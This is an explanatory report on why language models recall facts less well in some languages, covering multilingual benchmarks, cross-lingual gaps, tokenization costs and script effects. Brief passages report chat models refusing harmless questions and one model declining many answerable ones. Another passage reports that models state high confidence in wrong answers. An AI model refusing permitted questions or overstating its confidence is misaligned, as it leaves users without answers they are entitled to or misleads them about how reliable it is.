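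These models are now old, and some of their low scores reflect how they responded more than what they knew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8 on the English questions because the scoring program couldn't read the way it phrased its answers. Chat models also generally did worse than pretrained models without chat training, partly because they refused harmless questions.

Questions written separately for each language also differ in difficulty. Tagalog had the second-highest average, and the researchers suspect its questions were easier. To check for such effects, they had people translate all the local questions into English and ranked the languages again. Bengali moved from 26th place to fourth, and Hindi from 14th to fifth. The models therefore had trouble mainly with Bengali itself, since the Bengali questions were not especially hard.

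The same researchers also translated the English questions into the other 30 languages, as a developer would to build a cheap multilingual test. GPT-4o's scores on these translations differed from its scores on each language's own questions by up to 22 points. The ranking of the models stayed the same. Translated tests like Global-MMLU may therefore be good enough for choosing between models, but they are a poor guide to how well a model serves Khmer or Bengali speakers.

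*MSQA*, from researchers at ByteDance and Nanjing University, tested 21 newer models in July 2026. Its 1,064 questions in 11 languages cover history, beliefs, customs, expressions and cultural products, and annotators wrote them from local sources. The model answers in its own words. A judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then decides whether the response contains the accepted answer, allowing for other spellings, so the *MSQA* scores avoid much of the penalty that exact matching puts on names in other scripts. The score also takes account of questions that a model declines to answer:

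F = 2 × correct answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

| Language | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 79.7 | 66.5 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| Russian | 77.1 | 65.3 | 57.5 | 30.8 |
| English | 74.9 | 58.8 | 60.5 | 58.4 |
| Korean | 73.9 | 62.4 | 45.8 | 62.8 |
| Thai | 71.0 | 58.5 | 49.5 | 16.9 |
| Portuguese | 70.7 | 59.4 | 59.0 | 67.3 |
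| Malay | 70.4 | 51.8 | 37.9 | 39.1 |
| Spanish | 68.2 | 54.8 | 56.1 | 61.6 |
| Indonesian | 62.9 | 45.4 | 43.1 | 61.3 |
| Chinese | 56.8 | 44.5 | 50.9 | 11.3 |
| Japanese | 52.8 | 48.0 | 34.9 | 42.0 |
| All questions | 68.7 | 55.6 | 50.8 | 49.0 |

The best and worst languages are 22 to 27 points apart for the first three models. Thai scores well above Chinese for Gemini and GPT-5.5, which is surprising because far more text exists in Chinese. The order of the languages is partly due to the questions, which are easier on average in Thai and Portuguese, while the Japanese set has more questions about old history and beliefs. Each language has only 80 to 151 questions, so a single score could be off by about ten points either way.

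Comparing models within one language avoids the problem of uneven difficulty and shows the effect of the developer's choices. Doubao 2.0 Pro, a ByteDance model, scored 55.7 in Chinese, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it was 24 points behind Gemini overall. It scored only 30.9 in Thai and 27.6 in Japanese. It probably saw far more Chinese text in training, but nobody can confirm this unless ByteDance publishes the data. A smaller comparison in the paper weakly supports the same idea. CroissantLLM, a French-oriented model with 1.7 billion weights, answered 11 of the 84 French questions correctly, for a score of 13.1, while a general Qwen3 model of the same size answered three, for a score of 3.6.

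### Declining to answer and answering too confidently

Claude Opus 4.7 has by far the largest spread in the table, 58 points, but it probably knows more in Chinese and Thai than its low scores suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.9 in Chinese and 51.0 in Thai. Between the two versions, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 17.8% to 38.8%, and the share it got wrong fell from 34.1% to 21.7%, the lowest of all 21 models. If a model attempts ten of 100 questions and gets six right, the formula gives 2 × 6 / 110, or 10.9, which is close to Opus 4.7's Chinese score. Frequent refusals in Chinese and Thai would therefore explain the low scores, but this is a guess, because *MSQA* doesn't report refusals by language. If it's right, a Chinese speaker would get fewer correct answers from the newer model but also fewer wrong ones.

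Most models in the test, by contrast, answered nearly every question. GPT-5.5 declined only 1.7% of the questions and got 43.2% wrong. The researchers also asked models how confident they were, and most were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported a confidence above 90%. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 34 points for the best-calibrated model, a version of GPT-5.2, and 68 points for Qwen3-Next. Users therefore can't rely on a model to decline a question or report low confidence when its answer is likely to be wrong.

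Models that know more facts aren't necessarily better at declining questions they can't answer correctly. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 came first on a test of factual recall but 15th on a measure of how often models decline a question instead of answering it wrongly.

### The same question in the original language and in English

Uneven difficulty matters less if a model answers the same question in two languages. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tests models this way with more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. Native speakers helped collect the questions from school, university and licensing exams, and GPT-5.5 translated them all into English. About 78% of the questions had not been published before.

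GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions into four kinds by the knowledge they need. Some have the same answer everywhere, such as mathematics problems, and others depend on local rules, such as speed limits. The other two kinds are about a particular place. One covers widely documented facts that appear in English reference works, such as a country's major wars, and the other covers facts found mainly in local sources, such as those about folk instruments, regional dishes and minor historical figures. Two people independently sorted a sample of 100 questions into the same four kinds and agreed on 76, and GPT-5.5's label matched theirs on about 90% of those 76.

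The table gives accuracy averaged over languages. The first two columns of figures cover all questions, and the last two cover only questions about a particular place, in the original language.

| Model | Original language | English translation | Widely documented facts | Facts found mainly in local sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7 | 71.2 | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5 | 71.3 | 86.1 | 72.5 |
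| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5 | 70.2 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.1 | 66.8 | 79.4 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.3 | 64.7 | 80.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 58.6 | 62.0 | 62.7 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 54.5 | 59.3 | 61.6 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 | 47.0 | 38.4 | 29.5 |

The four frontier models (the first four rows) all did better in the original language, and nearly all the open models did better in English. Every model did worse on facts found mainly in local sources than on widely documented ones, by an average of 14.5 points for the frontier models. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that this result partly follows from sorting facts by how available they are in English, but the size of the drop is still informative.

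A frontier model could do better on a question in its original language than in English translation because it learned the fact from text in that language, or because the translation damaged the question. Questions with the same answer everywhere help to separate the two explanations, since a rule of algebra is no easier to recall in Turkish than in English. GPT-5.5 scored 78.7 on these questions in the original languages and 76.0 in English, and the 2.7-point gap probably comes from faulty translations or from exam questions that had leaked into the training text. On facts found mainly in local sources, the gap was 9.1 points (72.5 against 63.4). Subtracting the 2.7 points leaves about six that likely reflect the language in which the model learned the facts. The same subtraction gives about six points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and about five for Claude Opus 4.7.

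Earlier tests showed a similar pattern. In *MultiLoKo*, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 6.1 points higher on local questions in the local language than in English, while the weaker Mixtral models did better in English. In *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, Kang and Kim (2025) gave four models roughly 3,900 factual multiple-choice questions written in Chinese, Korean or Arabic, along with their English translations. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini scored 5 to 10 points higher in all three original languages than in English. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small did better in Chinese and Korean than in English, but worse in Arabic. So translating a question about local matters into English before asking it, long a common recommendation, can make a strong model less accurate.

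Increasing a model's size alone doesn't seem to remove its advantage in English. Romanou and colleagues fitted a regression to the open models' answers and found that larger models were more accurate, but they found no reliable evidence that the gap between English and the original language shrank with size. Gao and colleagues found a wider gap in the larger Llama model than in the smaller one.

*INCLUDE-2.0* can't rank languages because each language has its own exams, and Romanou and colleagues warn against using it that way. For example, the best model scored 31.7% on the Galician questions and 45.1% on those in Ewe, a language of Ghana. Galician is close to Portuguese and has far more text online than Ewe, so the model is unlikely to be worse at Galician. The Galician exam is probably harder, or some of its listed answers are wrong.

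### Right in both languages, in one or in neither

Two averages can be close even when a model gets different questions right in each language. Romanou and colleagues therefore sorted each model's answers by whether the model was right in both languages, one or neither. The table covers the questions that need knowledge of a particular place, including local rules. Romanou and colleagues report accuracy and the two middle columns, and the other two columns follow by subtraction.

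| Model | Right in both (%) | Original language only (%) | English only (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.3 | 13.6 | 3.8 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.3 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.6 | 12.3 | 8.0 | 24.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53.2 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 41.4 | 12.2 | 15.1 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.9 | 13.0 | 24.0 | 43.1 |

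The share of questions that a model answered correctly only in the original language hardly varies between models, while the share answered correctly only in English ranges from 4% to 24%. Better models therefore differ mainly by failing less often in other languages on questions they can answer in English.

Lucky guesses account for some of the two middle columns. With four options, a model that guesses separately in each language has a 56% chance of missing a question both times (¾ × ¾). It has a 19% chance of getting it right only in the original language (¼ × ¾) and the same chance of getting it right only in English. If all the questions GPT-5.5 missed in both languages (18.8%, last column) came from such guesses, it would have guessed on about 33% of the questions and got about 6% right in each language alone. Its original-only share is about five points above that, and its English-only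 share is below it. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 8B gives 14%, so its original-only share could be entirely luck, but its English-only share is ten points too high for that. These figures are rough because real guesses aren't independent: a model may favour the same wrong option in both languages. They suggest that GPT-5.5 has some knowledge it can use only in the local language, and that the small Llama has a good deal it can use only in English.

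Romanou and colleagues also tested each combination of model and language for a statistically significant difference between the original language and English. For the frontier models, 210 of 355 combinations showed a significant difference, and 208 of those favored the original language. For the open models, 855 of 1,800 did, and 674 of those favored English.

They then asked why a model that answers correctly in English sometimes fails in the original language. Of the questions it answered correctly in English, GPT-5.5 missed 10.7% in the original language when they needed local knowledge and 12.1% when they didn't. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 57.5% and 54.2%. No model's miss rate was more than 5.8 points higher on local questions. Most of these misses therefore seem to come from general trouble with the language, whatever the question is about.

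*MultiLoKo* measured the overlap on questions where the model had to write the answer itself. Of the questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly in at least one of the two languages (the local language and English), it answered only 46% correctly in both. Combined with its average scores, this means that out of 100 local questions it would get roughly 20 right in both languages, 15 only in the local language and eight or nine only in English. A user who asks in the local language would therefore get about 34 correct answers, although the model could answer about 43 of the questions in one language or the other.

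The models seem to lack some facts altogether. Romanou and colleagues identified questions on which their models as a group did no better than guessing in either language. These made up 13.6% of the questions about facts tied to a particular place, but 34.2% of such questions from Ghana, 30.0% from Nigeria and 25.3% from Ethiopia. On about half of the Ghanaian questions they identified, the models did significantly worse than guessing. That can only happen if many of them choose the same wrong option, which could mean a shared misconception or a mistake in the exam's answer key. The share of facts that the models lack may therefore be lower than these percentages.

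### Why a fact may not surface in another language

A model learns facts by learning to predict text. If a Hindi article gives the year in which the Indian sports organisation Kreeda Bharti began, training on it makes "1992" a likelier continuation of those Hindi words. Training on that article doesn't involve the Hebrew or Korean spelling of the name. A question in Hebrew will lead to the same year only if the model's inner layers turn the Hebrew words into something close to what the Hindi words produced. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research suggesting that models often convert a question into an English-like internal form, find the answer there and convert it back. Either conversion can go wrong, and the second seems to have failed in the "Londres" example from *PolyFact* in the previous section.

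Piratla and colleagues at Google found that names cause most of the loss in accuracy when questions are translated. They used ECLeKTic, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, with each question translated into eleven others. When they kept the original names in the translated questions, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60% to 70% of the lost accuracy, so the models evidently understood the rest of each question well enough.

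A model can apparently recognise a name even in languages where it has rarely encountered it. One Hindi question asks which part of a goddess's body fell at Pavagadh, a hill in western India. The model answered correctly in almost every language, although the researchers found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean. Across the whole set of questions, the number of languages in which a name appears online was a poor predictor of how many languages the model could answer in, and Piratla and colleagues don't know what does predict it.

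### Answers that scatter and answers that are consistently wrong

Two kinds of failure can look the same in an accuracy score. A model may have no access to the fact in the second language and give an unrelated answer, which is a systematic error. Or it may lean towards the right answer with less certainty, so that its answers scatter and it's sometimes right and sometimes wrong, which is a random error. Piratla and colleagues describe both with the formula that models use to pick their words, applied here to whole answers:

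P(answer k) = exp(α × zₖ) / Σ exp(α × zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the model's score for answer k, and α sets how strongly the model favours its top answer. In a random error, the scores stay the same across languages and only α falls. In a systematic error, a different answer has the highest score.

Suppose the model has three candidate years for Kreeda Bharti and gives 1992 a score of 3 and 1986 and 1995 scores of 1 each. It answers 1992 about 79% of the time in Hindi, with α at 1, and 58% of the time in Hebrew, with α at 0.5. If someone asks the Hebrew question ten times and takes the most common answer, that answer will be 1992 about 86% of the time. If the Hebrew scores had favoured 1986 instead, asking ten times would only make 1986 more likely to be the most common answer.

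So repeated sampling can distinguish the two kinds of error. Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers per question and language from five models (two versions each of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, and DeepSeek-R1). The more answers they averaged, the closer the averages for different languages became. For about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions, the averages became as close as two correct answers in different languages would be. The same was true of about 95% of questions on a second test, which mixes languages within multiple-choice questions. When a model's confidence in its answer in the original language was very high, it almost always gave the same answer in the other languages.

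The 90% figure is probably too high. The researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers, as a retriever does with passages, and compared the averages. Several different wrong names from the same field may well average close to the right one, so a small distance doesn't prove that the model favours the correct name. On numerical questions, too, the average can be right when few answers are. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to the Kreeda Bharti question averaged 1991.7, but they typically differed from that average by about eight years, so many users would get the wrong year.

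Kang and Kim's results can serve as a rough check. They asked Llama 3.1 70B each question three times and counted the questions it got right every time in one language and wrong every time in the other.

| Question set | Always right in original, always wrong in English | The reverse | Net difference, in points | Full gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 36 | 24 | 1.1 towards Chinese | 4.8 towards Chinese |
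| Korean | 51 | 27 | 1.8 towards Korean | 2.8 towards Korean |
| Arabic | 42 | 95 | 3.6 towards English | 4.1 towards English |

Most of the gap in Chinese comes from questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, as expected if errors are random, while nearly all of the gap in Arabic comes from stable differences. Three attempts are too few to prove that an error is systematic, but random error doesn't appear to dominate in every language.

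*MSQA* also sampled models repeatedly, up to 32 times per question, but interprets the results differently. Counting a question as right if any answer was right raised scores well above those for a single attempt, while requiring every answer to be right lowered them substantially. *MSQA* concludes that the models don't reliably know the facts and sometimes hit on them by chance, whereas Piratla and colleagues would say that the models have the knowledge but are uncertain. The most common answer should usually be right if the models have the knowledge, but often wrong if they are only lucky now and then. *MSQA* doesn't report the most common answer, so its results don't settle the question. For the hardest questions, even the best of 32 answers was often wrong, so repetition would not help there.

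### Pooling answers and switching languages

If the errors are random, a developer can reduce them by asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer, at several times the cost. Setting the model's randomness to zero is cheaper but can make its answers less accurate. At zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash always dated Kreeda Bharti to 1986, and it put the draining of Italy's Lake Fucino in 1870 instead of 1878.

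Piratla and colleagues also tried adding translations of the question to the prompt. They left out translations in the script of the original language because these could have revealed the name. The table shows how often each model was right in both the original and the second language.

| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 40.2 | 51.3 | 29.0 | 50.9 | 23.7 |
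| Question translated into English first | 41.9 | 54.7 | 27.9 | 50.1 | 36.2 |
| Question plus one translation | 42.8 | 51.9 | 31.7 | 54.5 | 30.8 |
| Question plus five translations | 45.3 | 55.6 | 32.5 | 54.8 | 35.7 |

Giving the models five translations of each question raised every model's score, by 3.5 to 5 points for the Gemini and GPT models and by 12 for DeepSeek-R1. English alone worked just as well for DeepSeek but slightly lowered both GPT scores. The translations came with the question set. A real system would have to produce them itself, and its errors would reduce the gain.

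Kang and Kim suggest a simpler remedy, based on the idea that a model recalls a fact more easily in the language in which it learned it. They told the model to reason in that language and answer in the user's. The table gives the accuracy of two models on questions from the three languages.

| Model and question set | Original language | English | English, with an instruction to think in the original language |
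|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Chinese | 71.7 | 61.2 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Korean | 78.1 | 67.6 | 69.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Arabic | 83.8 | 77.5 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, Chinese | 57.7 | 52.8 | 53.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, Korean | 69.6 | 62.1 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, Arabic | 79.9 | 74.7 | 75.5 |

The instruction helped in all six cases but always recovered less than a third of the loss. The largest gain, on the Chinese questions, came from a model that wrote most of its response in Chinese despite the instruction to answer in English. This suggests the benefit may come from writing text in the other language rather than from a change in the model's internal processing of the question. The reverse instruction, to think in English about a question in the original language, lowered both models' accuracy.

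Kang and Kim also tried to teach the habit through training. They continued training Llama 3.1 70B on 100,000 facts about Korean culture, written in Korean, and then tested it on questions about Korea in both Korean and English. Plain training barely changed the English score, which went from 62.8 to 62.9. Translating the facts into English first raised it to 64.6 but lowered the Korean score by 1.3 points. Adding "Let's think in Korean" before each Korean fact raised the English score to 64.5 without lowering the Korean score. This would avoid the need for translation, but the gain is only about 23 of 1,345 questions, and the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

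Neither remedy is likely to help much with a language that a model has barely seen. Piratla and colleagues limit their conclusions to languages with plenty of training text. Pooling answers works only when the model already favours the right answer, and for many of the questions from Ghana and Nigeria in *INCLUDE-2.0*, the models did not favour it even in English.

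## Script, amount of text and related languages as explanations of the gap

The experiments in the table differ widely on how much a language loses when developers leave it out of training. The gap is the average score on the languages left out minus the average score on those included, so a negative gap means the system did worse on the languages left out. For the MKQA baseline and FLix, the gap instead compares the same languages with and without the training. The last column gives the gap in a system that lacked the training: the translation pipeline for CORA, the untrained model answering from memory for LcRL and PolyFact, and the untrained model with the same search commands for MARS. The scoring measures differ between rows, so the sign and rough size of a gap matter more than the decimals.

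| Case | Stage without the languages | Languages left out | Gap in points | Gap without that training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MKQA baseline | fine-tuning | all except English | −6.3 (multilingual BERT), −0.5 (XLM-R) | – |
| CORA | fine-tuning | Hungarian, Vietnamese, Malay, Khmer, Norwegian, Turkish, three versions of Chinese | −6.3 | −8.8 |
| 2022 shared task, five systems | annotated data | Spanish, Swedish, Malay, Turkish, Khmer, Chinese | +0.5 to +3.0 | – |
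| CLASS | all of its own training | Dutch, compared with German | +0.1 | – |
| FLix | fine-tuning | 18, mostly from India | +2.2 | – |
| Command-R | official pretraining and instruction tuning | Finnish, Thai | +4.6 (Finnish), −31.6 (Thai) | – |
| LcRL on MKQA | reinforcement learning | German, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai | +2.3 (Qwen3-8B), −8.9 (Qwen3-4B) | +0.5, +0.1 |
| LcRL on XOR-TyDi QA | reinforcement learning | Bengali, Telugu | −35.5 | −5.4 |
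| MARS | reinforcement learning | German, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai | −3.0 | +2.1 |
| PolyFact | reinforcement learning | ten languages | −13.8 (OLMo-2), −13.1 (Qwen2.5) | −11.3, −11.9 |

The gap is large for Thai in Command-R, close to zero in CLASS and reversed in the shared task. Where the last column has a figure, much of the gap was often there without the training. PolyFact's unseen languages were already 11 or 12 points behind, and CORA's gap was smaller than the translation pipeline's. But reinforcement learning seems to have created a gap of about five points in MARS and nine in the smaller LcRL model. Bengali and Telugu lost more, but the untrained model was already 19 points behind in those languages when it searched. Leaving a language out of training can lower accuracy, but the biggest gaps come largely from something that set the languages apart beforehand.

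### Amount of text in pretraining

The amount of text available in a language is the obvious candidate for explaining the gap. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested open models in 101 languages with pairs of sentences that differ in one word ending, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, and guessing would score 50%. The paper grouped the languages by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The table shows the average score of the largest pretrained models from each of six families.

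| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 million | 36 | 65.3 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2 |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9 |
| over 100 billion | 7 | 97.9 |

Each step up the table adds less than the one before (18 points, then 11, then 4). If question answering follows the same curve, the amount of text would explain much of the difference between Khmer and German but very little of the difference between German and French. The counts are only a proxy for the real training data, which the developers haven't released for any of these models. A model can also learn a language's word endings without learning many facts in it.

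In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (August 2026), da Silva and Eicher tested a task closer to question answering. They gave five recent models the same articles in English, Portuguese and 16 other languages, with about 41 questions per article. The articles came from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, whose translators work in many languages that have little other text online. The models didn't have to search for the facts because they were given the articles, and they didn't have to write names in another script because the questions and answers were always in English.

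On the harder questions, token F1 was 45.6 with the English article and 7.8 points lower on average with the 16 target languages (95% interval 7.2 to 8.4). Portuguese, which has plenty of text online, was 6.1 points behind English. The average gap for the 16 languages was only 1.6 points larger, so most of the loss came with any switch away from English. Swahili scored 1.6 points higher than Portuguese, while Ayacucho Quechua scored 5.9 points lower, Aymara 4.8 lower and Fon, a language of Benin, 4.3 lower.

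Da Silva and Eicher then compared the gaps with each language's resource class on a scale that Joshi and colleagues published in 2020. It runs from 0, for languages with almost no digital resources, to 5, for those with the most, such as English. The rank correlation between class and gap was −0.594, where −1 means that a higher class always goes with a smaller gap and 0 means no relation. It is based on only 16 languages (Portuguese and 15 of the targets, since Ayacucho Quechua has no clear class), and the 95% interval runs from −0.85 to −0.14. The average gap was about 6 to 7 points in classes 2, 3 and 4, 8.5 in class 1 and 10.4 in class 0, where Fon is the only language in the sample. The trend therefore comes mainly from the languages with the least text, which is consistent with the grammar scores.

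The Fon result seems to be simply a failure to read the language. In a small side test of 36 questions, giving the models the English article raised their score by 14.7 points compared with no article, while giving them the Fon article raised it by 0.6 points.

A language's resource class, however, reflects annotated data and past investment as well as the amount of text, and languages in a low class tend to have other disadvantages.

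### Amount of Wikipedia text to search

Every language in that experiment had the same articles, so a shortage of documents can't explain the gap. A shortage matters more when a system has to search for evidence, but how much it matters depends on the questions. The evidence for most MKQA questions is in English Wikipedia, so a system that searches it loses little when Wikipedia in the user's language is small. For example, mLUKE+FiD handled Tamil questions by using English passages.

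Wikipedia in the question's own language matters much more for questions that native speakers wrote, as in XOR-TyDi QA, than for those in MKQA. When CORA could search only English Wikipedia, its performance fell far more on XOR-TyDi QA than on MKQA. A small Wikipedia may therefore be a serious handicap for the questions people actually ask, and experiments on MKQA would barely show it.

### How text is cut into tokens and what that costs

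Before a model reads a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list, which in current models usually holds between 100,000 and 260,000 entries. Developers build the list from a large collection of text by giving frequent sequences their own entries. A common English word therefore becomes one token, while the tokenizer splits a word in a rare script into single letters or even bytes, the units in which computers store text. A basic Latin letter takes up one byte and an Ethiopic character three.

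Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured the effect with parallel texts in 19 African languages, including one in N'Ko, an alphabet for Bambara and its relatives. His two main quantities are:

tokens per word = tokens in the text / words in the text

premium = tokens per word in the language / tokens per word in English

The table also gives his estimate of an assistant's yearly cost on GPT-5 at June 2026 prices if it handled a million requests a month, each with 1,000 words of input and 1,000 words of output.

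| Language | Tokens per word, GPT-5 | Premium, GPT-5 | Premium, Gemma 4 | Yearly cost on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | 1 | 1 | $183,000 |
| Hausa | 1.64 | 1.35 | 1.51 | $247,000 |
| Yoruba | 2.26 | 1.85 | 2.07 | $339,000 |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 7.36 | 2.47 | $1,345,000 |
| Bambara in N'Ko | 10.86 | 8.92 | 8.73 | $1,630,000 |

Generating more tokens also takes more time, so a 100-word answer takes about seven times as long in Amharic as in English. A model that can read 128,000 tokens at once has room for about 105,000 English words but only 14,000 Amharic ones. That is still ample for the five short passages in a typical question-answering system, where the extra tokens mainly add cost and waiting time.

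The cost estimates assume that the same message takes 1,000 words in every language. Amharic and Zulu express more in each word than English does, so their translations have fewer words. If an Amharic text needed 800 words for every 1,000 in English, its real premium would be 5.9 instead of 7.36. This correction would change the dollar figures but probably not the ranking.

Script is only part of the reason. Somide reports that in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026), Greek and Maltese both need about 3.1 tokens per word, even though Maltese uses the Latin alphabet. Developers can also remove much of the penalty. The Amharic premium was 9.68 with OpenAI's older tokenizer for GPT-4, against 2.47 with Google's Gemma 4, which has a larger vocabulary and apparently covers Ethiopic script well.

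Greater fragmentation also went with lower accuracy in *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which compared tokens per word with accuracy on translated exam questions in 16 African languages. The researchers fitted a line for each combination of ten models and five subjects, and all 50 lines sloped downwards. Twelve slopes remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In those, each extra token per word went with a loss of 8 to 18.5 points.

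Lundin and colleagues point out that languages with little training text also get few entries in the token list, and they didn't separate the two effects. Somide found no relation between token premium and GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 languages (a correlation of 0.039). GPT-4o answered 59% correctly in Amharic, which has a huge premium, and 37% in Wolof, whose premium is only 1.52. He attributes the difference to Wolof's scarcity in the training data, which is plausible, but he didn't measure it. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since Lundin and colleagues also found no slope for GPT-4o that stayed significant after correction. In da Silva and Eicher's data, the rank correlation between tokens and the comprehension gap was 0.455, but it fell to 0.10 once they controlled for resource class. Splitting text into more tokens raises the price of using a model, but its link with accuracy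 looks mostly like a side effect of scarce training text.

### Facts that stay in one language

Script could still matter by affecting how many tokens two languages share. Danish and English texts share many tokens, including names such as "Iran", while Thai and English texts share almost none. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested whether a model can pass facts between languages that have no tokens in common.

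They pretrained small bilingual models from scratch and slipped 2,048 invented facts into the text, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then asked multiple-choice questions and fitted the results with a straight line:

accuracy in A = α + β_A × mentions in A + β_B × mentions in B

score = 100 × β_B / β_A

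The score measures how much a mention in language B helps a model answer in language A, as a percentage of how much a mention in A helps. For English and Arabic it was 0.9%, so 1,000 English mentions helped answer an Arabic question about as much as nine Arabic ones. For English and Russian it was 1.9%. A model with seven billion parameters scored 5.9%.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the second language with another copy of English. The copy had the same text, split into tokens in the same way, but every token had a different ID number, so the two copies shared no tokens. The transfer score was −2.6%, which means no transfer apart from noise. When they tied half of each token's learned representation to its counterpart, the score rose to 82.7%. Separate tokens are therefore enough to stop facts from transferring, even when grammar, vocabulary and amount of text are identical.

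Separate tokens may not be the whole problem for real languages. The researchers also replaced each Arabic word with an English dictionary equivalent and spelled the remaining words in Latin letters. This raised the score to 12.6%, which is 14 times the starting value but only an eighth of full transfer. The main experiments used Arabic and Russian, so it's unclear how well facts would transfer between English and Danish.

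The distinction between having few tokens and having separate ones helps to make sense of another experiment. Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, pretrained 39 models with a billion weights each on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, alone or in pairs with English. They kept the token list at 64,000 entries but built it from 419, 20, 5 or 2 languages, so that the five languages got a small or large share. Their measure of transfer compares how well two models predict text:

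transfer = (loss of single-language model − loss of bilingual model) / loss of single-language model

A larger share of the list made the model's internal representations of translated sentences similar in earlier layers but didn't change transfer. With all four lists, adding English helped French most, left German about the same and made Arabic and Chinese slightly worse. That fits Gaber and colleagues' account, because a larger share gives Arabic more tokens of its own but no more tokens in common with English. However, German and French are also the two languages related to English, so four pairs can't separate the effect of shared tokens from that of relatedness.

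Languages written in two scripts give a cleaner test of the effect of script, and in two such tests models did better in the native script than in Latin letters. *VakyArth* (2026) posed multiple-choice questions on everyday language use in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, once in the native script and once in Latin letters. Models averaged 76.5% in the native script and 70.6% in Latin letters, though the difference varied by model and language. In *Script Gap* (2025), which used real health messages from India, GPT-4o scored 78.5 on messages in native scripts and 75.9 on messages in Latin letters. Converting the Latin-letter messages to native script raised the score to 80.1. Models apparently do best in the script used in most of their training text for a language.

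These tests measure understanding, whereas Latin script seems to help on MKQA with recalling and writing names. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) supports this with the local questions of ECLeKTic and *MultiLoKo*. In its regressions, models were about 12 or 13 points more likely to answer correctly when the question's language shared a script with the language the fact came from. In da Silva and Eicher's study, where the article supplied the facts and answers were in English, the correlation between a non-Latin script and the gap was 0. This result also supports the explanation, but it is weak evidence on its own because only three of the study's languages have non-Latin scripts.

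### Related languages in pretraining

CLASS and FLix suggested that a language left out of training can lean on a relative. The broadest evidence on this from pretraining is *ATLAS* (2025), in which Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues ran 774 training experiments with up to eight billion weights. (Shayne Longpre also led the work on MKQA.) To measure how much language S helps language T, they first trained a model on 42 billion tokens of T alone. They then trained one on equal parts of S and T and counted the tokens it needed to predict T equally well:

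transfer score = (84 billion − tokens needed) / 42 billion

If S doesn't help or hurt, the mixed model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in T, and scores 0. It scores 0.5 if it needs only 63 billion and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion.

Spanish, Portuguese and Catalan helped one another, as did Swedish and Norwegian, and Indonesian and Malay. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language. Pairs that shared a script averaged −0.23 and pairs that didn't averaged −0.39, a larger difference than the one for language family. So the typical partner's help didn't make up for the capacity it used, and a shared script reduced the harm. The researchers measured only 80 of the 1,444 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results. How much one language helped another was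 almost uncorrelated with how much it was helped in return (a correlation of −0.11).

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. The *ATLAS* version counts text in other languages at a discount:

effective text = own text + Σ τᵢ × text in language i + τ_other × all remaining text

Each τ is a weight the researchers fitted to their results. With one shared weight for all other languages, the formula explained 66% of the variation in loss for language mixtures not used to fit it. Separate weights for the three languages that most often appeared alongside the target raised this to 82%. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) also sums the transfer from all languages in a mixture into one number, and reports fits above 98% for English, French, German and Korean.

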